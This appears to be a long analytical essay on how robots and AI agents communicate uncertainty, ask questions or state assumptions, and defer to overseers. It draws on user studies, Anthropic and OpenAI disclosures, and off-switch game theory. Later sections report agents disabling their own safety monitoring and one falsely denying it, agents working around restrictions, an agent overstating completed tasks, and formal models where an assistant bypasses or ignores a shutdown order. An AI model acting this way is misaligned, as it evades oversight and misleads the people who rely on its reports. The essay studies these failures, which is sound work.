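Suppose a fork and a spoon lie side by side, and the display shows 80% for the fork and 20% for the spoon. The person pushes one unit straight ahead, towards both. Under the old formula, the push shortens either distance by 1 and takes 1 unit of effort, so its cost is 0 for both goals and the robot learns nothing. Under the new formula, it costs −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 for someone who wants the fork and −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 for someone who wants the spoon, so someone who wants the spoon is more likely to make this push. If the likelihood of an input is proportional to e raised to minus its cost, the probability of the fork drops from 0.80 to 0.69.

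When the person gives no input, both formulas give zero for every goal, so the robot's probabilities don't change. But α does change. The robot raises its share of control step by step, up to a maximum, for as long as there is no input, and lowers it again when the person pushes. In the equations, then, releasing the joystick lets the robot take more control without making it more confident in its guess, although Hoegerman and colleagues describe the release as confirming that guess. The display could still show 80% after the robot has taken over almost entirely.

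Twelve people then used the arm for three kitchen tasks: fetching salt or pepper, bringing a can to a mug, and placing a fork or spoon beside a plate. They did each task without a display, with a display and the old method, and with a display and the new method. They gave significantly fewer inputs with the new method in all three tasks, and rated it higher for control and for predicting their goals.

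These results support the general idea better than its details. The new method combines the new cost with the rule for raising α, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Hoegerman and colleagues also conclude that people intervene more when the displayed guess is wrong, but they report tests only of overall input, which fell. In the first laboratory study, they seem to have counted thirty pairs of trials from ten people as thirty independent results, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

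### When silence would mislead

In these experiments, the person sat in front of the robot holding a joystick. Outside the lab, however, a principal may be in a meeting when the assistant announces, "I'm going to delete the old drafts at five o'clock unless you tell me not to."

Suppose everyone who wants deletion leaves this message unanswered, and 95% of those who want an archive object if they read it. Starting from 0.7, Bayes' rule gives very different results depending on how many people read the message:

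| What the principal saw | Belief in deletion after hearing nothing |
|---|---|
| No message | 0.70 |
| A message that half of principals read | 0.82 |
| A message that every principal reads | 0.98 |

Deleting is better than asking only if the probability that the principal wants the files deleted is above 0.96. With these figures, silence would be enough reason to delete only if about 95% of principals read such messages in time. An assistant that assumed everyone did would raise its probability from 0.70 to 0.98 and delete the files, when the evidence might justify only 0.82.

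Mullen and colleagues' results suggest that silence is better evidence of agreement when the person has noticed the robot's signal. People who were busy with a game made poor use of a display that they had to go and look at, so their inaction would have shown little about whether they agreed with it. Inaction after a squeeze on the wrist would be better evidence, because the person must have felt it. An assistant could ignore silence until it knows that the principal has opened its message.

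Even an attentive person may have other reasons to stay silent. Someone whose motor impairment makes each correction tiring may put up with a wrong goal. A principal who hasn't made up her mind has nothing to object to yet, and an employee may hesitate to overrule a system their employer chose. In Liu and colleagues' system, the robot takes full control as soon as the user lets go, however unsure it is. They acknowledge that they did not directly test a confident but wrong robot, whose assertive movements might be harder to resist.

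How a person objects to a robot's behavior can also be evidence of what they want. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) observes that a person who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it, so switching it off was presumably the better response to what the robot was doing. This inference assumes that the person could have given a correction. An engineer at the vendor may stop an agent without knowing what the customer wants, and the agent would then be wrong to infer the customer's wishes from the stop.

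### Questions that show what the robot has learned

People also draw conclusions about a robot from what it asks. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, studied a robot that learns how someone wants the dishes put away by showing two ways of doing it and asking which is better. After a few answers the robot is sure that it should stack the dishes but unsure how high to carry them. It could now ask several kinds of question:

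| Question | First option | Second option | What the person concludes | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Carries the dishes low and stacks them | Carries them high and doesn't stack them | The robot is unsure about height and, wrongly, about stacking | Which height the person prefers |
| Revealing | Starts low, ends high, stacks them | Starts high, ends low, stacks them | The robot knows about stacking but not about height | Nothing, since both have the same average height |
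| Combined | Stays low and stacks them | Starts high, then comes down and stacks them | The robot knows about stacking but not about height | Something about the preferred height |

Standard methods choose the question with the greatest information gain, the measure described earlier for language models. Habibian and colleagues add a second term:

score = information gain + λ · belief the person would have, after seeing the question, in what the robot has actually learned

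The second term needs a model of how people interpret questions. Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect the options to resemble what the robot has learned, so people infer that the robot is unsure only about the features that differ between the options. In their example, the robot has learned with certainty that the stacking distance should be 0, and its estimate of the height is 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. If both options stack the dishes, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, their average and spread match the robot's estimates exactly and the question gets the highest possible likelihood, 1. If the higher option also leaves a dish one unit away from the stack, the likelihood falls to e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

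Each answer leaves the robot with less to find out, so the first term shrinks towards zero. The robot therefore uses its early questions to gather information and its later ones increasingly to show what it knows. In simulations, this robot learned as fast as one that asked purely informative questions, and the simulated person had to remember only the last three questions to follow its progress. The simulated person learned no more about the robot's learning from purely informative questions than from random ones.

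Fifty people online watched questions designed to be revealing and correctly identified which of three preferences the robot was unsure about. In a laboratory study, ten people found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing than informative ones, and were about equally satisfied with what the robot had learned from each type.

Another ten people did two tasks that tested whether this understanding was useful. In the first, Habibian and colleagues secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup the person wanted. After twelve combined questions, people recognised that the robot had learned their other preferences but not this one. After twelve informative questions, they were unsure whether the robot had learned any of their preferences.

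In the second task, people could stop teaching and put the robot to work whenever they thought it was ready, up to a limit of twelve questions. The robot had usually learned enough after two to four questions. With informative questions, people answered all twelve and never put it to work. With combined questions, they put it to work after about six. They still answered a few more questions than necessary, but they did not stop too early, which would be the more dangerous mistake.

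The study leaves open what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. A revealing question ought to expose the mistake, since someone who wants the dishes side by side would see them stacked in both options. But people could only choose an option or say "I don't know", so they couldn't reject what both options shared. Some participants also said they didn't know which part of a question to focus on when each option matched a different part of what they wanted.

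A robot that communicates through movement has to use the same two demonstrations to show what it knows and ask about what it doesn't. An assistant that writes can avoid most of this conflict by using separate sentences, such as "I'll leave the final versions where they are. Should I delete the older drafts or archive them?"

### Saying what the person doesn't already know

Recent robots have also begun to put their doubts into words. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee across a table, always keeping the cup upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. The demonstrations look the same whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

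One robot compares how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations with how much it varies in simulated runs where that feature did or didn't matter. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after no guidance or after only watching the robot. An assistant could do the same for a principal who has archived some drafts and deleted others with no obvious pattern. However, someone who has just heard the laptop mentioned may start avoiding it, and the robot may then mistake a response to its own question for a long-held preference.

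A robot can also show what it has learned by changing its behaviour. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that a person who sees the robot adjust after each correction can tell how it interpreted that correction. If the robot makes its changes in batches, the person may not know which correction caused which change.

When several people teach a robot at different times, none of them can follow how its beliefs change. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) gives the example of a family in which one member teaches a robot on Monday where the cutlery goes and another shows it on Thursday where the mugs go. The first person then comes back and teaches it about mugs again, because their idea of what the robot believes is out of date, even though the robot's belief is correct.

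Mirenzi and Admoni compared two remedies. The robot could summarise its belief, or it could estimate what the teacher thinks the robot knows and make the true statement that would most correct that impression. In their experiment, 101 people took turns with a simulated second teacher. The robot ended up closer to the intended behaviour with the targeted correction than with the summary or no statement. But when Mirenzi and Admoni counted only the improvement from participants' own teaching, the targeted correction was better than no statement but no better than the summary.

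The idea matters when members of an organisation share an assistant. If a colleague has told the assistant to keep anything involving contracts, the most useful thing it can tell the principal about the shared folder may be "I already know to leave the contracts" rather than its probability of deletion. To choose that message, the assistant must also estimate what the principal believes about the assistant, and that estimate can be wrong too. Mirenzi and Admoni's robot, for example, assumes that its teacher takes in every statement it makes.

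### What groups of ten can establish

Ten people can be enough to detect an effect that nearly everyone shows. If each person tries two versions of a system and there is no difference between them, all ten people will do better with the same version only about once in 500 experiments, and at least nine will about 2% of the time. At least eight will about 11% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance. Actual measurements carry more information than this count, but small groups are still best suited to detecting large, consistent effects. The difference Habibian and colleagues found between people who deployed the robot and people who never did is large enough to detect in a small group, but their figure of about six questions is too imprecise to use for planning.

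Finding no difference in a small study is weak evidence that there is none. Mullen and colleagues had only ten participants, so a passive display may still be useful, with any saving in steering time too small or too uneven to detect. Belsare and colleagues had 25, which is still too few to show that the extra percentages in their displays make no difference.

Small studies are worst at finding rare failures, which an overseer most needs to know about. If one person in ten would let go of the joystick without having noticed a wrong goal, a twelve-person study would have a 28% chance of including no such person. If only one in a hundred would, the chance would be 89%.

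Some of these findings have support from more than one laboratory. Mullen, Hoegerman, Habibian and their colleagues all worked at Virginia Tech, but teams in Utah and Hefei have since found that people correct or steer a robot less when they can see its guess. The intended users are people with motor impairments, but most participants came from university communities. The average ages that the Virginia Tech and Utah researchers reported were between 23 and 29.

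In most of the experiments, the researchers also told participants what to want, such as the green cube or the bottles on the top shelf. This gave the researchers a right answer to score against, but it excluded people who were still making up their minds. Habibian and colleagues let people teach the robot their own preferences. One of the ten participants changed preferences several times while answering the robot's questions, so the researchers could not tell when the robot had learned what that person wanted.

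## Asking a question or stating an assumption

The robots in those experiments showed their guesses to someone who was already holding the controls, but a software agent often works while its principal is busy elsewhere. If the agent is unsure what she wants, it can stop and ask her a *clarifying question*, or state what it has assumed and carry on.

Asking a question and stating an assumption differ mainly in what happens if she does nothing. If the AI asks, the old drafts stay in the shared folder until she replies, but if it states an assumption, it goes ahead with the work unless she notices the statement and objects.

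### The case for each policy

Asking works best for choices that only the principal can settle. In a note on building trustworthy agents, Anthropic separates gaps that an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent, which only the user can answer. It describes an agent filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent doesn't know the limit, but it can look it up in the company's expense policy. By contrast, an assistant can't learn for certain whether the principal would miss the drafts by searching the shared folder. A question also alerts her to the choice before anything happens to the files.

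The main argument for stating assumptions is that a task can contain many small choices. Suppose reorganising the folder involves 20, and the assistant guesses each one correctly 95% of the time. It will get at least one wrong in about 64% of such tasks, so it can't keep its guesses to itself. But asking about every choice would interrupt the principal 20 times to prevent one mistake on average, whereas she could read a list of 20 assumptions in a minute or two. The assistant can also keep working while she is in a meeting. If she only half knows what she wants, she may find it easier to object to a result than to answer an abstract question.

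Asking a question and stating an assumption both fail if the assistant never notices the choice or the principal never reads the message. Stating an assumption also requires that the principal can still reverse the action when she reads about it.

### How often a coding agent asks

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) covers about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller, and Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

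Anthropic then had Claude sort samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by their cause. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical facts it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
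| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about an unclear request. Many of the choices between approaches probably involved preferences too, since a user may care whether a fix is quick or thorough. But a third of the stops were to get test results or access, which have little to do with what the user wanted. The doubling therefore doesn't directly measure uncertainty about preferences.

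Anthropic takes the doubling as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Counts of questions aren't enough to show how well calibrated Claude is, because they leave out how many choices were open. If a complex task had ten times as many open choices as a simple one, an agent that asked twice as often would be asking the user about a much smaller share of them.

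The counts also leave out assumptions that nobody noticed. If Claude Code guesses what a user wants and the user never finds out, the session has no question or interruption and looks the same as one in which everything was clear. Some interruptions to supply missing context may be cases where Claude Code should have asked first, but the table can't show how many. To judge whether Claude Code asks when it should, a researcher would need a sample of tasks in which someone had marked every choice that was the user's to make.

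The results may not carry over to work other than programming. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and Anthropic suggests that people may take longer to trust agents in law, medicine or finance, where checking an agent's work can require significant effort. A principal can't run a test to see whether her drafts went to the right place, so she has to look for herself.

### Approving without reading

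Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. In its note on trustworthy agents, Anthropic says that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to these prompts. It doesn't say how often, and this would be hard to measure from ordinary logs, because a click looks the same whether or not the user has read the prompt. Researchers could test this directly by mixing an obviously wrong request in with routine ones and counting how many people approve it.

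The usage study found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose above 40% by 750 sessions. In those sessions, users had turned off the approval prompts rather than approving them unread. Experienced users still supervised Claude Code, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and intervening, and argues that regulators should not require approval of every action.

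This is plausible, but as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The figures also don't show how many mistakes these users let through. For agents that other companies built on Claude, Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

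Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8% of these agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that sought approval only for those would ask about once in every 125 actions, and a user could reasonably be expected to read that many requests. The estimate again depends on Claude's classification, and an action that looks reversible in isolation may not be. For example, moving a file is easy to undo, but not after someone empties the destination folder.

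The form of the question probably matters as well. It is easy to say yes to "Delete 40 files?" without thinking, but "Delete or archive?" can't be answered with a yes, so even a hurried principal has to read enough to choose.

### Pausing at choices that belong to the user

People who can't easily see what an agent is doing depend most on the agent asking them. For *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) spent a week recording how four blind or low-vision people used an agent to operate websites. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours tied for the lowest price, and the agent put one in the basket without mentioning the others.

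The agent reported finishing 484 tasks but had done only 189 of them correctly. In 113 cases it had made an error. In the other 182, more than a third, the request had left a choice open and the agent had made that choice itself. Sometimes the user had left out a detail such as a travel date, and sometimes several options fitted the request equally well. Interviews afterwards showed that participants had almost never realised there were other options.

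Morae is an agent that Peng and colleagues built to hand such choices back. At each step it does the following:

1. It identifies the actions it must take before it can tell whether a choice is open, such as sorting products by price.
2. It asks itself whether several options fit the request or whether the request leaves something out.
3. If so, it checks whether it has collected enough detail for the user to make an informed choice.
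4. If it has, it pauses and presents the options. If not, it gathers more detail first.

The third step stops Morae from asking too early. "Which sparkling water would you like?" is a poor question before the agent knows which ones share the lowest price. The question is easier to answer when the agent also lists their flavours and ratings.

Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause at a particular step. An agent simply told to pause when the user's preference was unclear did so at the right step in only 19% of the tasks that needed it, compared with 59% for OpenAI's Operator, a commercial web agent, and 70% for Morae. About 40% of Morae's pauses were still unnecessary or too early. Morae completed more of the tasks that needed a pause than Operator did (66% against 51%) but fewer of those that didn't (45% against 55%), so an agent that mostly receives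 clear requests might do better without the extra questions. Morae ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the trade-off is more informative than the percentages.

Ten other blind or low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and a basic agent for shopping, calendar and document tasks. With Morae, they made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences, against 3.0 with Operator and 1.9 with the basic agent. They also completed more tasks with Morae, but took 129 seconds per task, compared with 87 for Operator. All ten preferred Morae. Its spoken and other audible feedback may explain part of this, since Operator's picture of a remote screen was hard for them to check.

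One participant wanted Morae to show how confident it was in the options it suggested, to help them decide when to explore the page on their own. Another was comfortable with fewer pauses but thought other users might want more. Peng and colleagues propose scoring each step by how much it needs a pause, and adapting the threshold for pausing to the user and the stakes.

### When the agent lists what it assumed

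*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on stated assumptions. It reports three studies that used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could check the agent's work through a running log, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three of the participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents can get different prices. Two people noticed this, one because they happened to be watching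 at the right moment and the other because the agent had asked them. Participants liked being asked about such things and wanted more questions, preferably all in one interruption.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, and a short text cited its evidence. A "specification" listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. However, the tasks differed between formats, so some of the gap may reflect errors that were easier to spot. The specification also took the longest to check.

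Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the third study's interface around the specification. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original log. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

The researchers report differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. They use cut-offs of 0.2 for a small difference, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one.

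| Measure | Original log | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People who caught an error caught it faster with the new interface, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so there may be no real difference. Across all answers, the time saved was only about 12 seconds.

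Listing the assumptions slightly improved accuracy but did not help this group catch more errors. The reported percentages and averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers and missed 11 with either interface. Accuracy rose because they wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers than they did with the log. When people missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right if the assumptions were listed. The size of that increase is very uncertain because there were only 11 missed errors per interface, but an overseer who is wrongly confident has less reason to check again.

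Some features of the study may have hidden a benefit of stating assumptions. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which would tend to reduce any difference between the two interfaces. They also judged answers to questions the researchers had chosen, whereas a principal who reads "I assumed you live outside Washington" knows at once whether it is true. Several participants said the assumptions would be more useful in everyday life, and three disagreed with some of them and would have changed them for their own purposes.

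### Why a reasonable assumption can reassure wrongly

One participant in the third study approved an answer because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. People gave this kind of reason whether they were right or wrong.

An agent tends to adopt an assumption because it is plausible, so its wrong assumptions look almost as reasonable as its right ones. Suppose the assistant's assumption about the drafts has a 70% chance of being right, and an engineer would find 95% of right assumptions and 90% of wrong ones reasonable. By Bayes' rule, if the engineer finds this one reasonable, the probability that it is right rises only from 70% to 71%. The engineer may feel much more certain than that after reading a tidy explanation, but the assumption's plausibility is only weak evidence that it is true of this customer.

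An assumption may also have little to do with the user. Magentic-UI consistently treated the aquarium's visitors as non-residents but visitors to a Seattle children's museum as residents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that the museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium requires residents to tick a box. The agent apparently took whichever route was easier on each website. An assistant might similarly assume that its principal wants files deleted because the folder has a delete button and no archive button. "I assumed you wanted these deleted" would then sound like a judgement about the principal, even though the assumption came from the software's design.

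Ticks can also mislead. In the study, the interface showed a green tick if the agent's log wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. The researchers suspect that a row of ticks contributed to the false confidence, and one participant complained that the tick made the system look completely certain. As with the lists of goals discussed earlier, a list of assumptions draws attention to what is on it, so a reader may think the agent made no others, although two participants did become suspicious when a list was very short.

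Letting people test an assumption may work better than asking them to read about it. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's search terms and filters in place. If the agent looked for a flat in the wrong city, the user can see this and change it on the page. In a study with 14 people, the tool significantly reduced the time and effort of checking, among tasks that people completed correctly. This restriction, similar to the one on the time saving in the aquarium researchers' last study, leaves out the people whom the display misled. For the drafts, the agent could open the archive with the 40 moved files selected and a button to put them back.

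### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI updated its *Model Spec* on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that, as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out people's intentions.

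The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. By his account, a model facing an ambiguous request should cover all the possibilities if it can. It should check with the user if it expects they might not endorse the request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. OpenAI also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model may raise considerations that could change the user's mind, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made.

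An assistant can cover every reading of an ambiguous question in its answer, but it often can't act on every reading of an ambiguous request, since it can't both delete a draft and keep it. Mowshowitz also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. OpenAI has moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects to a level that users can explicitly override. A principal could now tell the assistant to stop mentioning what else it changes, which would hide some of the assumptions she most needs to see.

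Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a guideline from a previous version of the spec that told models to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Guidelines were the weakest kind of rule in the document, and context alone could override them.

Anthropic leans further towards asking. In its note on trustworthy agents, Anthropic says it puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing instead of assuming. The note also quotes Claude's constitution, which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from the model and favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. However, Anthropic recognises that an agent loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful if it stops at every possible question.

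Claude Code's Plan Mode is a compromise between asking and assuming. The agent shows its whole plan for the user to edit and approve before it starts. The plan is in effect a list of assumptions that the user reads while they are still easy to change, and it replaces many interruptions with one. But the agent can include only the choices it foresees. Magentic-UI also let users edit its plan in advance, and the question of residency still came up only when the agent reached the aquarium's ticket page.

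In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct intended to guide the development of its own models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task if it can finish only by working around the rules. This is clear guidance when the assistant knows it lacks permission to delete something, but it helps less when the assistant may do either of two things and doesn't know which one the principal meant.

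All these texts describe what the developers want. OpenAI says that its models in everyday use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Both companies disclosed failures in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

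In cases like these, the agent should question what it is allowed to do, as well as what someone wants. The instruction doesn't mention the monitoring, and the agent treats the omission as permission. A rule to state assumptions might expose this, since "I assumed I could switch off the monitor" would alarm almost any reader. But one of OpenAI's agents falsely denied what it had done, so an overseer can't depend on the agent's account. Anything the agent must never assume it may do needs a technical barrier, as well as a rule to state assumptions.

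### The shared folder, both ways

The assistant could write to the principal in either of these ways:

| Policy | Message |
|---|---|
| Question | "Should I delete the 40 old drafts, move them to the archive, or do something else? I couldn't undo a deletion, and the team could still edit archived drafts. I won't touch anything until you reply." |
| Stated assumption | "I took 'clear out' to mean archive, not delete, and 'old' to mean more than 12 months old. I've moved 40 drafts to the archive, where the team can still edit them. Reply 'undo' to put them back." |

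Asking is better if the principal is at her desk and the assistant would otherwise delete the files. It is also better if archiving could do harm that she can't reverse, for example if people outside the team can read the archive and a draft contains someone's salary. In both cases, her silence is safe because the assistant leaves the files alone until she answers.

If she is on a flight and the folder has to be clear tonight, stating an assumption is better than asking. The assistant has chosen archiving, which she can reverse, even though it thinks she more likely wants deletion. Under the payoffs used earlier, archiving is almost as good as asking. The message states two assumptions because either could be wrong. For example, she might agree about archiving but still need a draft from 14 months ago.

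"I assumed you wanted the drafts deleted, so I've deleted them" also states an assumption, but it doesn't help her, because the drafts are gone by the time she reads it. Announcing the deletion an hour beforehand would help only if the assistant knew she had seen the announcement.

An engineer at the vendor would use the messages differently. They can't answer the question for the customer, but they can see from it that the agent has stopped and that the customer has to decide. They can check the stated assumption against the customer's account, for example by looking for a rule against archiving. Finding no such rule would not confirm what the customer wants.

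The assistant can also use both policies in one message: "I've moved the 40 old drafts to the archive, where the team can still edit them. Do you want me to delete them? I couldn't undo that." This clears the folder but leaves the irreversible step until the principal replies. The move would still be a mistake if she wanted the drafts in her private folder, since colleagues could edit them until she read the message. If the assistant has any sign that she is worried about edits, it should ask before moving anything.

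## Whether more communication always makes an assistant safer

An assistant that asks questions, lists its assumptions and reports its doubts seems bound to be safer than one that works in silence. The argument runs as follows:

1. The assistant and its overseer want the same outcome.
2. The assistant reports honestly what it believes.
3. The overseer understands the report.
4. So the overseer makes better decisions, and the assistant has more reason to wait for them.

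The last step includes two claims, that decisions improve and that deference increases. In the original off-switch game, a rational human knew what the action was worth and the robot did not, so waiting for the human never lowered the payoff. If each of them knows something the other doesn't, one can happen without the other, even when all three premises hold.

### The file-deletion game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives both players private information. In its main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Another agent writes the deletion code, which works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations of system version and code are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

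| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens to the files) | +5 |

The assistant can run the code at once, cancel it, or wait for the person to decide. Suppose it always waits and cannot send messages. On version 1.0, running the code has an average payoff of −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, the average is 2, so she approves. The overall average payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

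The assistant does better if it runs the 1.0 code without asking and waits only when it has the 2.0 code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, so the code now runs in every case except the crash, and the payoff is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. No other pair of strategies does as well. A cooperative assistant therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person, because if it always waited, its knowledge would go unused.

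If the assistant can tell her which code it has, she approves only when the code matches her computer. The payoff rises to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the assistant can always wait for her decision. This is the benefit expected from communication. But the payoff would also be 2 if she told the assistant her version instead, and the assistant could then make every decision itself. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it knows, the other can safely make all the decisions. A principal who fully explains her wishes gets a better result, but she also removes the assistant's reason to check with her.

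### A channel with too few messages

Most real messages leave something out, and Garber and colleagues show that a limited channel can make the assistant defer less than no channel at all. Their abstract example can be pictured as another choice about running code. The person has one of four computers, all equally likely. The assistant has code A or code B, each with a small probability p, or else code C. Each entry below is a payoff multiplied by the probability of that code, so the entries can be added and divided by four to get the expected payoff.

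| | Code A (rare) | Code B (rare) | Code C (common) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Computer 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Computer 3 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| Computer 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

- With no messages, the assistant always waits. The person approves only on computer 4, for a payoff of 30/4 = 7.5.
- With two possible messages, the assistant can use them to tell her whether it has A or B, and run C without asking. She approves A on computers 1 and 4, and B on computers 2 and 4. The payoff is (15 + 15 + 9) / 4 = 9.75.
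- With three messages, the assistant can name every code and always wait. She also stops C on computers 1 and 2, and the payoff is (15 + 15 + 11) / 4 = 10.25.

With two messages, the assistant waits only when it has A or B. If p is 1%, it waits 2% of the time, compared with 100% with no messages. It uses the messages for the cases where her decision matters most and handles the common case on its own.

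With exactly these payoffs, the assistant could also score 9.75 by always waiting and using one message for both A and C. Changing each −1 to −0.75 breaks the tie, since running C without asking then scores 9.875 and always waiting scores 9.8125. The result therefore holds, but a small difference in payoffs may determine whether an assistant always defers or hardly ever does.

Telling the person more about her own situation can also make the assistant wait for her less often. In a variant of the file-deletion game with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if she knows only the first digit of her version. If she knows the full number, the best strategy is for the assistant to wait when it has one kind of code and run the other kind without asking, and the payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

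Garber and colleagues argue that it can matter that the assistant waits less even if the payoff rises, because the payoff in such a model may leave out part of what the person cares about. Someone who gets a say 2% of the time has few chances to notice the omission. Garber and colleagues do not establish how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. A developer who adds a short status label to an assistant's requests could still check whether the assistant makes as many requests as before.

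### When feedback takes time

Garber and colleagues assume that both players share one payoff, that they make a single decision, that waiting for the human doesn't reduce the payoff, and that she is rational. Dropping the third assumption is enough to reduce deference in the file-deletion game, even with full messages. Suppose each wait subtracts c from the payoff. With the 1.0 code, waiting is worth 1.5 − c and running the code immediately is worth 1, so the assistant stops waiting when c is above 0.5. With the 2.0 code, waiting is worth 2.5 − c and acting alone is worth 0, so the assistant keeps waiting until c reaches 2.5.

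In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) relax the assumptions of the original off-switch game in a similar way. (CIRL is the older name for assistance games.) They point out that a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be practically useless, so the best robot will sometimes act on a guess.

Freedman and Gleave also let the game run for 100 rounds, with one action worth −1 and another worth +1. The robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the action is bad, but it stays on because it has 99 rounds left to propose something better. They fix this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. With that reply available, an order to shut down means that no other action is worth trying, so the robot obeys it.

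Human error is harder to fix, and it can make overruling people worthwhile even in the original game. People probably make more mistakes when judging long plans, so a designer could have them judge one small step at a time. But they would then have to answer many more questions, each of which takes time.

### An honest report of a wrong belief

An assistant can report its belief truthfully and still mislead if the belief is badly wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system that can take a safe option worth 1 or a gamble equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the system count the −50 as +54. The faulty system takes the gamble whatever the human says, and ignores an order to shut down. The −50 outcome therefore happens 5% of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than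 2, no strategy the human adopts can make the average positive.

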